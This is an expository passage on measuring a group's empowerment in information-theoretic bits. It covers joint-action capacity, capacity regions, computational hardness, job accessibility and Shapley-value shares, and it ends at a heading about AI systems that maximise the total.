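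Guaranteed options that belong to different people can always occur together. Suppose Ann has an action that ensures an outcome in the set $X$ whatever anyone else does, and Ben has one that ensures an outcome in the set $Y$. If both take these actions, the outcome must be in both $X$ and $Y$, so the two sets have at least one outcome in common. The same holds for any two groups with no members in common. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) lists this property, called superadditivity, among the standard conditions on effectivity functions.

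Adding more people does not change the argument. If person $i$ can guarantee any one of $k_i$ personal outcomes, then every combination of these outcomes can occur. The joint feasible set $J$ contains all of those combinations, so

$$\sum_i \log_2 k_i \le \log_2 |J|$$

A person who can guarantee nothing adds 0 bits, so the total is never too large. Calculating it doesn't require estimating what other people want or how they are likely to behave.

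The drawback is that every contested option scores zero. In the locked room, Ann can guarantee that she stays but not that she leaves, because somebody else might take the key first. She has one guaranteed option, worth 0 bits, and so does everyone else. The total is 0 bits, the same as if there were no key. It rises to 10 bits only when everyone has their own key.

Counting only guaranteed options captures one loss that the excess missed. If one of the ten cooks has a valve that could cut off the others' gas, the other nine can no longer guarantee that they can cook, and the guaranteed total falls from 10 bits to 1. This agrees with Schmidt's account of the valve.

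However, the method gives the wrong answer to Gray's telephone objection. A telephone exchange with 1,000 subscribers and 50 lines guarantees nobody a call, because 50 other people might already be on the phone. Its subscribers can nearly always get through, but they score 0 bits, the same as people with no telephones.

Relaxing the guarantee a little makes the total too high again. In the bank with 1,000 depositors and enough cash for 300, each depositor can be sure of withdrawing money if at most 299 others come that day. Counting this as a guarantee gives a total of 1,000 bits, about 123 more than the depositors have together. The proof works only if each person's guarantee holds whatever all the others do.

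The total can also be too small because two people can sometimes guarantee together what neither can alone. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the result depends on whether the sides match. Wang points out that neither player can force a match or a mismatch, but the two together can force either. The staircase lamp with two switches has the same structure. Neither Ann nor Ben has a guaranteed choice alone, but together they have 1 bit.

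The count also depends on which actions the model includes. In Stavrianos's worst case for someone working on a team project, the rest of the team break the person's knees and laptop. If the model of the ten kitchens includes burglary and arson, the cooks have no guaranteed options either. A researcher therefore has to decide which kinds of interference to include, and that decision can change the total from 10 bits to 0.

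Economists have suggested less strict ways to describe control. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* records both the outcomes a person can bring about and those she can rule out. Suppose Ann can refuse any one of three work shifts, and her manager then chooses between the other two. She cannot guarantee any particular shift, but she can rule out the one she likes least. Ruling out an outcome means guaranteeing that one of the others happens, so the proof of compatibility covers this kind of control too. Counting this kind of control does not help in the locked room, where Ann can rule out leaving but not staying.

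In *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, Bervoets proposes judging a procedure by the strategy that leaves the fewest possible outcomes. If only Ann's own outcome counts, she can leave just one possible outcome by sitting still. The criterion therefore gives her full control whether she has one key or ten, so it cannot measure what more keys would add.

Rules can turn contested options into guaranteed ones. If a rule gives Ann first claim on the key, she can guarantee either leaving or staying, and the total rises from 0 bits to 1. A fairer rule is possible when people can divide the resource. Suppose Ann and Ben share the tank of 10 units, and either could empty it before the other takes anything. Neither can guarantee getting any water, so the total is 0 bits. If a rule reserves 5 units for each person, each can guarantee any whole number of units from 0 to 5 (2.58 bits). The total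 is then 5.17 bits. If the rule also lets each person use whatever the other leaves, all 66 original pairs of amounts can still occur, so the joint figure stays at 6.04 bits.

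## Measuring the outcomes people can reach together

Even when a rule reserves half the tank for each person, the guaranteed total of 5.17 bits is 0.87 bits less than Ann and Ben have together. This guaranteed total, like every other correction so far, starts from one score per person. A researcher can instead measure the joint feasible set directly. If actions can fail, listing the set's members is not enough, but the researcher can treat acting as sending a message, as in the one-person case.

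### One channel for the whole group

Joint-action empowerment treats the whole group as a single sender. If $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the people's actions and $S$ is the state that results, then

$$E_{\text{joint}} = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n; S)$$

This is the formula for one person's empowerment, except that an "action" is now a full list of what everybody does. The maximum is taken over every way of assigning probabilities to such lists. In the locked room, one way to reach it is to give eleven lists a probability of 1/11 each. In one list nobody moves, and in each of the other ten a different person takes the key while the rest sit still. Each list has a different result, so the group's empowerment is 3.46 bits, the same as counting gave.

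Van der Heiden and colleagues used a measure of this kind, joint empowerment, as a training reward. They wanted simulated agents to respond to their partners instead of relying on fixed expectations about them. Their first measure, transfer empowerment, is the most information that one agent's action could carry into another agent's next action. It needs a calculation for each ordered pair of agents, so ten agents need 90 calculations, and the number grows with the square of the group's size. Joint empowerment needs only one calculation for the group, and they say the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. They describe it as the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism".

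In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and none was assigned a particular landmark. With a standard training method, the agents succeeded 80.5% of the time and had a collision rate of 53.3%. Adding a reward for joint empowerment raised the success rate to 95.9% and cut the collision rate to 13.3%. The pairwise measure gave a success rate of 89.9% and a collision rate of 43.3%. Agents that crowd each other can reach fewer future states, so the reward encouraged them to spread out. In one run, an agent skipped its nearest landmark and chose one farther from its partner.

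The reward also helped three simulated cars share a road. The collision rate fell from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on a road with obstacles.

These results are evidence that joint empowerment can help agents do a task. They don't support it as a goal in itself, because the agents still earned a separate reward for covering landmarks or staying on the road. The agents also shared an aim, unlike ten prisoners who each want the only key.

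### With and without a plan

The eleven lists in the locked room require a plan, because nine people have to sit still while the tenth takes the key. Capdepuy and colleagues distinguish the joint capacity, which allows people's actions to depend on one another, from the total capacity, which requires everyone to act independently. The formula above uses the joint capacity.

Suppose each prisoner independently tries for the key with the same probability, and a lottery settles who gets it if several try. The best probability is about one in eight, and the result then carries 2.84 bits. This is 0.62 bits less than with a plan, mainly because the result sometimes depends on the lottery.

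A plan can matter more than that. In one channel that Capdepuy and colleagues analyse, two agents determine the result if they choose the same action, and chance determines it if they don't. For example, Ann and Ben might each vote to open or shut a window, with a coin toss to settle any disagreement. If they agree on their votes beforehand, they control the window completely and have 1 bit. If they vote independently, they have at most 0.5 bits, and they disagree half the time when they reach that maximum. With the other's vote fixed, each has 0.32 bits, so their individual scores add up to 0.64 bits. This sum is more than they can achieve together without a plan but less than they can achieve with one.

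The extra half bit comes from whatever the two votes have in common. Suppose Ann and Ben toss one coin to decide both their votes. A passer-by who sees the window then learns how the coin landed, which is 1 bit, but a friend who watched the toss learns nothing new. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that coordination never increases the capacity for an observer who already knows everything the agents used to coordinate. A group's joint-action empowerment therefore includes control that may belong to whoever writes the plan.

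The benefit of a plan also depends on small details of the situation. In the corridor where two agents cannot share a tile, the figures change with the distance between them:

| Empty tiles between the agents | Acting independently (bits) | With a plan (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

With two empty tiles between them, the agents can't get in each other's way in one step, so a plan adds nothing. If they can't stand still, a plan adds nothing at any of these distances, and the pair has 2 bits at each one. Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that maximise measures of this kind to start coordinating on their own, or to move where they don't interfere with each other.

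A researcher has to choose between the two capacities based on whether the people concerned can make and keep an agreement. Ten people in one room can talk to each other, but thousands of drivers choosing a route usually can't.

### A limit for every group

A single joint figure does not show how control could be shared. Engineers keep that information when they describe a multiple access channel, in which several senders transmit to one receiver. They use a capacity region, which contains every combination of individual rates that the senders can achieve at the same time.

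Suppose Ann and Ben share an office, each has an identical heater, and each decides every day whether to switch it on. The office is cold if both heaters are off, warm if one is on and hot if both are on. When it is warm, nobody can tell whose heater is on. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the bits per day that Ann and Ben can each get across, the limits are

$$R_A \le 1, \qquad R_B \le 1, \qquad R_A + R_B \le 1.5$$

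The third limit is 1.5 because, if each heater is on half the time, the office is cold on a quarter of days, warm on half and hot on a quarter, and that mixture carries 1.5 bits. Ann can have a full bit if Ben accepts half a bit. The observer can tell Ben's choice from the temperature only on cold and hot days, so Ben has to spread his messages over several days. Once the observer has worked out what Ben did, they can use the temperature to work out what Ann did. If Ann and Ben take turns having the full bit, they average 0.75 bits each. They cannot have 1 bit each, even though that is within both individual limits.

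With more people, every group has its own limit. Madiman gives the general condition for senders who act independently. For a given set of action probabilities, every group $G$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in G} R_i \le I(A_G; S \mid A_{-G})$$

Here $A_G$ is what the members of the group do and $A_{-G}$ is what everyone else does. The full region includes everything possible under any independent set of probabilities, as well as the averages people can reach by alternating between these sets.

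In the example from Zhu and colleagues, each of the three transmitters can send at most 7.97 bits, each pair at most 8.97 in total, and all three at most 9.55. They could reach 9.55 by sending 3.18 bits each, or by one sending 7.97 while the others send 1.00 and 0.58. Zhu and colleagues proved that both arrangements are stable, since no group of transmitters could change its rates in a way that benefits all its members.

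Group limits can show who competes with whom. If ten people are locked in five rooms, two to a room, and each room has one single-use key, each person alone has 1 bit. Two people from different rooms have 2 bits together, but two roommates have only 1.58. The individual scores are the same as in the original room, and the joint figure of 7.92 bits for all ten does not show which people are in conflict.

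### Group goals

In their footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring any group's power by its capability to attain collective goals. The population's figure could then depend on the power of every possible group, not only that of each person. They do not develop the idea, but their formula for one person's power extends to a group if each goal specifies which members get out.

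Suppose the members of a group carry out an agreed plan and each person outside it tries for the key with probability 1/2. With $\zeta = 2$, the results for the shared key and for ten private doors that each open one time in five are:

| People in the group | Power with one shared key (bits) | Power with ten unreliable doors (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
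| 9 | 2.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 0.57 |

Individual powers are the same with the key as with the doors, but group powers differ. People who agree about the key stop competing for it, and all ten together can decide for certain who leaves. Agreement does not make an unreliable door more likely to open, so with the doors a group's power is the sum of its members' powers.

Combining the groups into one figure is harder. If all 1,023 groups that ten people can form go into Heitzig and Potham's formula for $P$ with $\xi = 1$, the result is −9.34 with the key, −9.72 with the doors and −10.00 with neither. This separates the key from the doors more clearly than the individual version did. But the group of ten contributes only about 1/7,000 of the sum inside the formula, because the formula gives most weight to groups with little power, and there are far more of those. The 252 groups of five contribute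 much more, although nothing about the room makes groups of that size important.

Measuring a group's power also requires a model of how groups behave. Heitzig and Potham's formula for individuals allows for a person's mistakes, and a version for groups would have to allow for disagreements and broken promises. Ten prisoners who all want the same key may never agree on who should have it, in which case the 3.46 bits overstate what they can achieve.

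### Who makes the choice

Suppose a guard takes the key and alone decides which of the ten people leaves, if any. The same 11 outcomes are possible, so the joint figure stays at 3.46 bits. It would also be 3.46 bits if the ten people voted on who should leave, because the number of joint outcomes does not depend on who chooses between them.

Joint-action empowerment gives the same answer if the joint action includes the guard's actions. If it includes only the prisoners' actions, the answer is 0 bits, because nothing they do affects the result. Leaving out the guard's actions solves the problem when the guard is clearly an outsider, such as an AI system whose own control should not count as human empowerment. It doesn't help when the guard is one of the people concerned. If Ann is a prisoner but has sole control of the door, the ten people still have 3.46 bits together, all of which comes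 from her actions.

The plain sum has the opposite fault in this case. When Ann controls the door and the other nine are powerless, she has 3.46 bits and everyone else has 0, so the sum equals the correct joint figure. When everyone can reach the key, the sum rises to 10 bits. This increase reflects the spread of control to more people, but only because the sum counts the same departures several times.

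The limits for smaller groups give information about who holds power that the joint figure leaves out. Ann alone has 3.46 bits, and any group without her has 0. In the original room, when everyone else sits still, one person has 1 bit, a pair has 1.58 bits, and a group of $m$ people has $\log_2(m+1)$ bits.

### Counting outcomes and counting people

A group can also have many outcomes to choose from even when few of its members can get what they want. With the shared key, 11 outcomes are possible, but only one person can leave. If three of the ten people instead have private doors that always open, only 8 outcomes are possible, but three people can leave.

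| Way out for the ten people | Joint outcomes | Joint figure (bits) | Most people who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 11 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Three private doors | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Three shared keys | 176 | 7.46 | 3 |
| Ten private doors | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

Three shared keys let out no more people than three private doors, but their joint figure is more than twice as high because the group can choose which three people leave. That choice is a real advantage, particularly for the seven people without doors. However, the higher figure reflects how much the group can decide, and people who want to get out may care more about how many of them can leave.

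The two counts diverge further in larger groups. A single key shared by 100 people gives 6.66 bits, more than the 6 bits from six private doors. Locking an eleventh person in the original room would raise its joint figure from 3.46 to 3.58 bits, because one more person could be the one who leaves. That person's loss would appear only if the calculation also included what they could have done outside.

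Van der Heiden and colleagues note that empowerment does not depend on whether the agents' reactions to one another are good, and they rely on the task reward to select useful behaviour. In the locked room, a separate reward for each person who gets out would also select useful behaviour, but a researcher would then have to decide how many bits of empowerment one person's exit is worth.

### Computing the joint figure

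If people can follow a plan, finding the best set of probabilities is a convex problem, so a method that keeps making small improvements will not get stuck at a second-best answer. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972, is a standard way to solve it. Large groups are difficult to handle because the number of combined actions grows so quickly. If each person has two possible actions, ten people have 1,024 combinations and thirty people have more than a billion.

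Van der Heiden and colleagues avoid listing every combination by training two neural networks. One generates combined actions, and the other predicts from the resulting state which actions the agents took. The second network's accuracy gives a lower bound on the joint empowerment, so poor predictions make the group appear to have less control than it has.

If people have to act independently, the problem is no longer convex. Two people can both vote to open, or both vote to shut, without coordinating. They cannot produce a half-and-half mixture of those two outcomes, because their votes would then be correlated. An algorithm therefore cannot safely average two good answers to look for a better one.

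Leditzky, Alhejji and colleagues (2019) proved in *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* that this problem can be extremely hard even for two people. Their proof starts from the well-known puzzle of deciding whether any set of answers to yes-or-no questions meets every condition on a list, where each condition is about three of the questions. They turn the puzzle into a channel. Ann chooses a condition and answers its three questions, while Ben chooses one question and answers it. If Ann's answers meet her condition and do not conflict with Ben's, the resulting state shows which condition and question they chose. Otherwise the state is random.

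If some set of answers meets every condition, Ann and Ben can both follow it, and the state always shows what they chose. Otherwise, some of their choices produce noise, and the pair has slightly less control. Calculating the pair's control precisely enough would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows of such a method. Leditzky and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a given pair of rates lies in the capacity region is NP-hard if the permitted error shrinks with the cube of the number of possible results.

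Approximation avoids part of this difficulty, because comparing two societies rarely requires that much precision. Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues (2022), in *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels*, give an approximation method for any channel with two senders. For a fixed error, such as a tenth of a bit, its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. The method is efficient if one sender has only two actions, as each prisoner does. Stopping it early still gives an upper bound. These guarantees apply only to two people, so they don't cover a group of ten.

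A quicker approach is to solve a convex relaxation of the problem, which gives only an upper bound. Seshadri and colleagues proved that a bound of this kind can be arbitrarily far above the true value. For example, in the matching game with a thousand doors, a relaxation that lets Ann and Ben coordinate gives almost 10 bits, although they can have at most 2 bits without a plan.

*Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2022) proves that no algorithm can take an arbitrary channel and compute, or even approximate, the action probabilities that achieve its capacity. One difficulty is that the best probabilities can change abruptly. If two actions have almost the same effect, a tiny difference between them can determine which one a person should use and which one they should never use. This matters less for measuring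 empowerment, because the capacity in bits hardly changes when the best action does.

#### Appointments and assignments

Counting the outcomes people can reach together can be hard even when every action is reliable. Suppose a clinic has three appointments, at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. Ann can come at 9:00 or 10:00, Ben only at 9:00, and Cara at 10:00 or 11:00, and each of them can also stay at home. Their separate options multiply to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, or 4.17 bits. But no two people can have the same appointment, which rules out five combinations and leaves 13, or 3.70 bits.

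Finding the largest number of people the clinic can see is easy, even with thousands of patients. If Ann has the 9:00 appointment and Cara has 10:00, there is no place for Ben. But if Cara moves to 11:00 and Ann moves to 10:00, Ben can have 9:00. Computer scientists call this a matching problem and have fast methods that search for such chains of moves until no one else can get an appointment.

Finding how many bits the people have together is much harder than finding how many people the clinic can serve, because it requires counting all the possible assignments. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast exact method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

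Here too, an approximate answer may be enough. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair showed in 1989 that random sampling can quickly estimate the number of assignments to within any chosen percentage. Because bits are a logarithmic measure, an estimate that is 10% too high adds only 0.14 bits to the joint figure.

#### The number of groups

Measuring every group makes the task even larger, since $n$ people can form $2^n - 1$ groups. Thirty people can form more than a billion groups, and each one needs its own calculation.

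Sometimes most of those calculations are unnecessary. In the locked room, and for transmitters of equal power, a group's limit depends only on its size, so a researcher needs only ten figures for ten people instead of 1,023. When people act independently, the limits also have what Madiman describes as decreasing marginal returns, meaning that a person adds less to a large group than to a smaller one within it. For a given set of action probabilities, a researcher can then find the combination of rates with the highest weighted total by adding people one at a time, without checking every group. This shortcut can fail when people coordinate. In the matching game with a thousand doors, Ben has 1 bit alone but adds almost 9 bits when he joins Ann.

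Methods that keep one score per person and treat other people as noise need much less computation. In Shah and colleagues' approach, the computation per round grows only with the square of the number of agents. Their flock of 125 agents has 15,500 ordered pairs, but about 4 × 10³⁷ groups.

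## Dividing a joint total among individuals

The joint total for the locked room is 3.46 bits whether everyone can reach the key or Ann alone controls the door. To find out how control is distributed, a researcher can divide this total among the ten people. The shares add up to what the group can do together, and a person with little control gets a small share.

### Counting each job once

Transport researchers face the same problem when they measure access to jobs. The usual measure adds up the jobs a person could travel to from home, giving less weight to distant ones. Only one person can fill each job, but the measure counts it for everyone within reach.

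Soukhov, Páez and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing spatial availability, a singly-constrained measure of competitive accessibility*, divide each job among the people who could travel to it. In the simpler notation of a later paper, Soukhov, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *A family of accessibility measures derived from spatial interaction principles*, the number of jobs available to neighbourhood $i$ is

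$$V_i = \sum_j O_j\,\frac{P_i\,f(c_{ij})}{\sum_k P_k\,f(c_{kj})}$$

Here $O_j$ is the number of jobs at place $j$, $P_i$ is the number of workers in neighbourhood $i$, and $c_{ij}$ measures how long or expensive the journey between them is. The weight $f$ falls as $c_{ij}$ rises. For each place, the fractions add up to 1 across the neighbourhoods, so the shares add up to the total number of jobs.

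Suppose one job centre has 500 jobs. Hillside is close by and has 200 workers, and Riverside is farther away and has 600:

| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 600 |
| Weight for the journey | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Usual count for each worker | 400 jobs | 200 jobs |
| Neighbourhood's share of the 500 jobs | 200 | 300 |
| Share per worker | 1 job | 0.5 jobs |

The usual count adds up to 200,000 jobs across all 800 workers. The shares add up to 500, and they show that a Hillside worker has twice the access of a Riverside worker. The average share for the area is 0.625 jobs per worker.

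The usual count also gives Hillside workers twice as much, but it does not always reflect differences in competition. In an example that Soukhov and colleagues take from a 1998 paper by Shen, the usual count is 27,292 jobs for each of two towns, although one has 50,000 people and the other 150,000. The shares are 1.34 jobs per person in the smaller town and 0.89 in the larger one.

Those per-person figures are the same as Shen's, so spatial availability doesn't change which neighbourhood has more per person. Soukhov and colleagues trace Shen's formula back to Weibull in 1976 and say that Shen rediscovered it. Health researchers use a version called the two-step floating catchment area method. They divide the supply at each clinic by the number of people who can reach it, and add up these ratios over all the clinics within a person's reach. The advantage of spatial availability is that a researcher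 can meaningfully add the numbers of jobs it reports. *Multimodal spatial availability* extends it to people in one neighbourhood who travel in different ways, and the shares still add up to the number of jobs.

#### Jobs in Toronto

Soukhov and colleagues applied the method to 771,496 full-time workers who lived and worked in the city of Toronto, using a 2016 travel survey and estimated driving times. The usual count came to 4,370,250 jobs when added up over the city's zones, while the shares added up to 771,496.

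The first total is 5.7 times the second, but this ratio depends on the scale of the travel weights, so it is not the number of times the usual method counted each job. Doubling every weight would double the usual total but leave the shares unchanged, because the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each share.

The usual count was higher throughout the city, especially near large concentrations of jobs. The data contain one job per worker, so a zone with a share above 1 is better placed than average. Soukhov and colleagues suggest building homes in such zones, and adding jobs or improving transport where the share is below 1. They note that more homes near the centre would reduce the shares of people near the city's edge.

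The calculation leaves out traffic congestion and anyone who commutes across the city boundary. The shares of people near the edge therefore omit some competitors and some jobs they could take.

#### Inequality that comes from distance

In an example from the 2025 paper, 490 doctors serve three zones with 40,000, 100,000 and 60,000 people. If people are very reluctant to travel, the zones have 33.4, 16.7 and 31.6 doctors per 10,000 people. If distance hardly matters, all three have between 24 and 25.

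The total is 490 doctors in both cases, so only the shares show that the largest zone is badly served in the first. The paper also describes a version that fixes the amount each zone receives as well as the amount each place supplies. That version can predict who will travel where, but it can't show unequal access between zones because the researcher sets each zone's total in advance.

### Shapley shares

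Dividing one exit equally among ten prisoners gives each a tenth of an exit. To divide the 3.46 bits of joint choice, a researcher needs a rule that takes account of what different groups can do. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines it as the amount a player can expect to add to a group formed at random.

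Let $v(G)$ be the number of bits in the joint feasible set of group $G$ when everyone outside the group stays put. If $n$ people join one at a time in a random order, person $i$'s share is the average amount that $i$ adds on joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{G \not\ni i} \frac{|G|!\,(n-|G|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(G \cup \{i\}) - v(G)\right]$$

The sum covers every group that does not include $i$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $G$ join before $i$.

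In the locked room, a group of $m$ people has $\log_2(m+1)$ bits. The first person to join adds 1 bit, the second adds 0.58, the third adds 0.42, and the tenth adds only 0.14. The ten contributions add up to 3.46 bits. Each person is equally likely to join at any point in the order, so each person's share is 0.346 bits, compared with the 1 bit a person would have alone.

If Ann alone controls the door, nobody else adds anything to any group's total, so her share is 3.46 bits and everyone else's is 0. If everybody can reach the key, the joint total is the same but the shares are different.

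*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's value. People who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares, and a person who never adds anything must get nothing. Finally, each person's share in two games added together must equal the sum of their shares in the separate games. This last condition suits totals measured in bits, because the bits from unrelated choices add.

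The same paper gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two of them can form a majority, so all three have equal shares of the voting power. A member's Shapley share depends on how much the member adds to groups, which can be quite different from the member's size.

### Giving Ann a private door

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are locked in a room with one shared key. They have four joint outcomes, or 2 bits, so each person's Shapley share is 0.67 bits. If Ann also gets a private door, Ben or Cara can use the key whether or not she leaves, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 joint outcomes, or 2.58 bits.

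| Order of joining | Ann adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ann, Cara, Ben | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Ben, Ann, Cara | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Cara, Ann, Ben | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Cara, Ben, Ann | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Ann's separate score is 1 bit with or without the private door, because she could always leave if the others sat still. The door raises her Shapley share from 0.67 to 1 because the others can no longer take her way out. Ben and Cara also gain a little, since Ann no longer needs the key.

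Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, proved a result that explains where the 0.79 comes from. Any game of this kind is equivalent to a list of facilities, each with a fixed value and a fixed set of users. A group's value is the total value of the facilities its members use. Splitting each facility's value equally among its users always gives the Shapley value.

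Ben and Cara have 1 bit each when scored separately but only 1.58 bits together, so their scores overlap by 0.42 bits. In Dubey's terms, each has a private facility worth 0.58 bits and they share one worth 0.42. Splitting the shared facility equally gives each of them 0.79 bits. Ann's bit does not overlap with anybody else's, so she keeps all of it.

#### A shortcut for counting what people can reach

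Calculating a Shapley share generally requires a value for every possible group, but Dubey's result avoids this when the facilities are easy to list. If a group's value is the number of jobs that at least one member can reach, each job is a facility, and its value is divided equally among everyone who can reach it. The formula for spatial availability gives the same answer if every journey has a weight of 1 (possible) or 0 (impossible).

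Michalak and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, used a similar shortcut for networks. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of ways to measure importance in networks, includes their formula for a game in which a group's value is the number of people it contains or is directly linked to. Each person counts as 1, which the formula splits equally between that person and everyone directly linked to them. Suppose one person is linked to four others, who are not linked to each other. The middle person's share is 4 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 2.2, and each of the others gets 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7.

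The calculation takes time proportional to the number of people and links, so it is practical for very large networks. Michalak and colleagues observe that power in such a network comes from links to powerless people. Similarly, access to a job counts for more when few other people can reach it.

### Whether anyone can use a share

Nobody in the locked room can exercise 0.346 bits of choice. Ann has one bit if the others sit still and none if Ben has already left with the key. In *Voting power measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2005) similarly argue that voting researchers confused a voter's influence over the result with a share of a fixed prize, and wrongly treated influence as something that voters could transfer and add up. Passing a law cannot be divided among three parties the way cabinet seats can.

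Some shares correspond to something people can have. In the office with two heaters, Ann and Ben have Shapley shares of 0.75 bits each, which is what they get on average by taking turns. The prisoners cannot take turns with the key because it works only once, but they could draw lots for the right to decide who leaves, if anyone. The winner would have all 3.46 bits, so each prisoner, with a one-in-ten chance of winning, would have 0.346 bits on average.

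If the winner of that lottery could use the key only to get out, each prisoner would have just 0.1 bits on average. The rest of the 0.346 bits comes from the power to choose which other person leaves, which most prisoners probably care less about. Felsenthal and Machover's objection therefore holds if someone reads the share as describing what Ann can do, but not if it only measures how much of the group's choice to credit to her.

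Another response is to credit groups as well as individuals. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, divide the information that several causes carry about a result among all possible sets of those causes. A set gets credit only for information that its smaller subsets don't already provide. If Ann and Ben each flip their switch for the staircase lamp at random, neither switch alone gives an observer any information about the lamp, so the whole bit is credited to the pair. Shapley shares would instead give each person half a bit.

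Ay and colleagues derive their method from an extension of the Shapley value. The method's terms are never negative and still add up to the total, and they describe the lamp more accurately than two half-bits do. But the method would need up to 1,023 terms for ten people, and the terms for groups would not show how much empowerment any one person has.

### What absent people might do

The shares calculated so far assume that people outside a group stay put. If they instead do whatever would most restrict the group, any group of fewer than ten people in the original locked room has 0 bits, because an outsider could take the key. Ten people together still have 3.46 bits, and everyone is in the same position, so each person's share remains 0.346.

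Ann's private door makes a large difference. She can still guarantee 1 bit, whether alone or with either Ben or Cara. Ben and Cara have 0 bits without her, because she could take the key even though she doesn't need it. All three together have 2.58 bits, of which Ann's share is now 1.53 and Ben and Cara's shares are 0.53 each.

Ann can only leave or stay, so her own choice can give her at most 1 bit. The extra 0.53 bits reflect her ability to spoil the others' choice. A researcher studying bargaining may want to include them, since Ann could demand something in return for leaving the key alone. But they are a strange addition to a measure of what Ann can do for herself, and including them rewards the power to block other people.

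Engineers have studied the same issue for radio transmitters that share a channel. La and Anantharam (2003), in *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel*, assume that users can demand more capacity by threatening to jam everyone else. Madiman compares this with the case where outsiders do not interfere. Without jamming, the transmitters can always send simultaneously at the rates given by their Shapley shares.

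That result can fail when there is jamming. According to *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009), the Shapley shares then make the agreement among all users unstable, because some group has an incentive to break away. La and Anantharam also considered the condition about adding games unsuitable for this problem. They replaced it with the requirement that no user envy another, and proved that exactly one division meets their conditions. That division is always feasible and stable.

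Cooperation may not benefit everyone. *The Gaussian Multiple Access Wiretap Channel with Selfish Transmitters* (2024) considers users who share a channel with an eavesdropper, and places no restrictions on what outsiders do. In one class of channels, all the users benefit from cooperating and a unique fair division is achievable. In other channels, cooperation may not benefit every user, even when there are only two. Dividing the joint total would then credit users with shares of an arrangement that some of them would refuse.

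### Choosing between methods

Different rules can produce quite different shares from the same facts. For the room where Ann, Ben and Cara share a key and Ann has a private door, four methods give:

| Method | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each exit equally among those who can reach it | 1.33 exits | 0.33 exits | 0.33 exits |
| Divide the joint bits in proportion to separate scores | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits |
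| Shapley shares, with outsiders staying put | 1 bit | 0.79 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Shapley shares, with outsiders interfering | 1.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

Splitting the exits credits Ann with a third of the key as well as her own door, which is more than she could use. Dividing the bits in proportion to separate scores gives Ann the same share as the other two people despite her private door, because all three have the same separate score. Shapley shares, calculated with the people outside each coalition staying put, credit Ann with exactly the choice that nobody competes for, so they are the most reasonable measure here of each person's part in the joint choice.

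Shapley shares work less well for the two neighbourhoods because they can miss the Riverside workers' longer journey. If a group's value is the number of jobs that at least one member can reach, and everyone can reach the job centre, each of the 800 workers gets 0.625 jobs. Spatial availability reflects the longer journey by giving 1 job to each Hillside worker and 0.5 to each Riverside worker. A researcher could include distance in a group's value, but would have to decide how much a long journey should count, as Soukhov and colleagues do when they choose $f$.

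### When somebody new arrives

If an eleventh person enters the locked room, each Shapley share falls from 0.346 to 0.326 bits. Ann has not lost any ability, and she could still leave if the others stayed where they were. Similarly, if 400 more workers move to Riverside, a Hillside worker's share falls from 1 job to 0.71, although the job centre and the journey have not changed.

The fall reflects real competition if the newcomers want the same jobs. The usual count would stay at 400 jobs per Hillside worker however many people moved in, which would mislead anyone planning where to build homes. But a newcomer with a private door and no access to the key would leave everyone else's share unchanged, because they would add 1 bit to the joint total and get all of it.

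A new member can also increase an existing member's share of power. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, call this the paradox of new members. They found real cases after new states joined the US Electoral College and after new countries joined the European Community's Council of Ministers. Suppose one party has 51 seats and another has 49. The larger party can win every vote alone, so the smaller one has no power. If a third party joins with 5 seats, a majority needs 53 of the 105 votes, and any two parties can provide it. The party with 49 seats now has a third of the power, although its fraction of the seats has fallen.

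A person's share may therefore change even when their own resources and abilities stay the same. To assess Ann's own position, a researcher still needs her separate score, which stays at 1 bit when the eleventh prisoner arrives.

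## What an AI system that maximises the total would do

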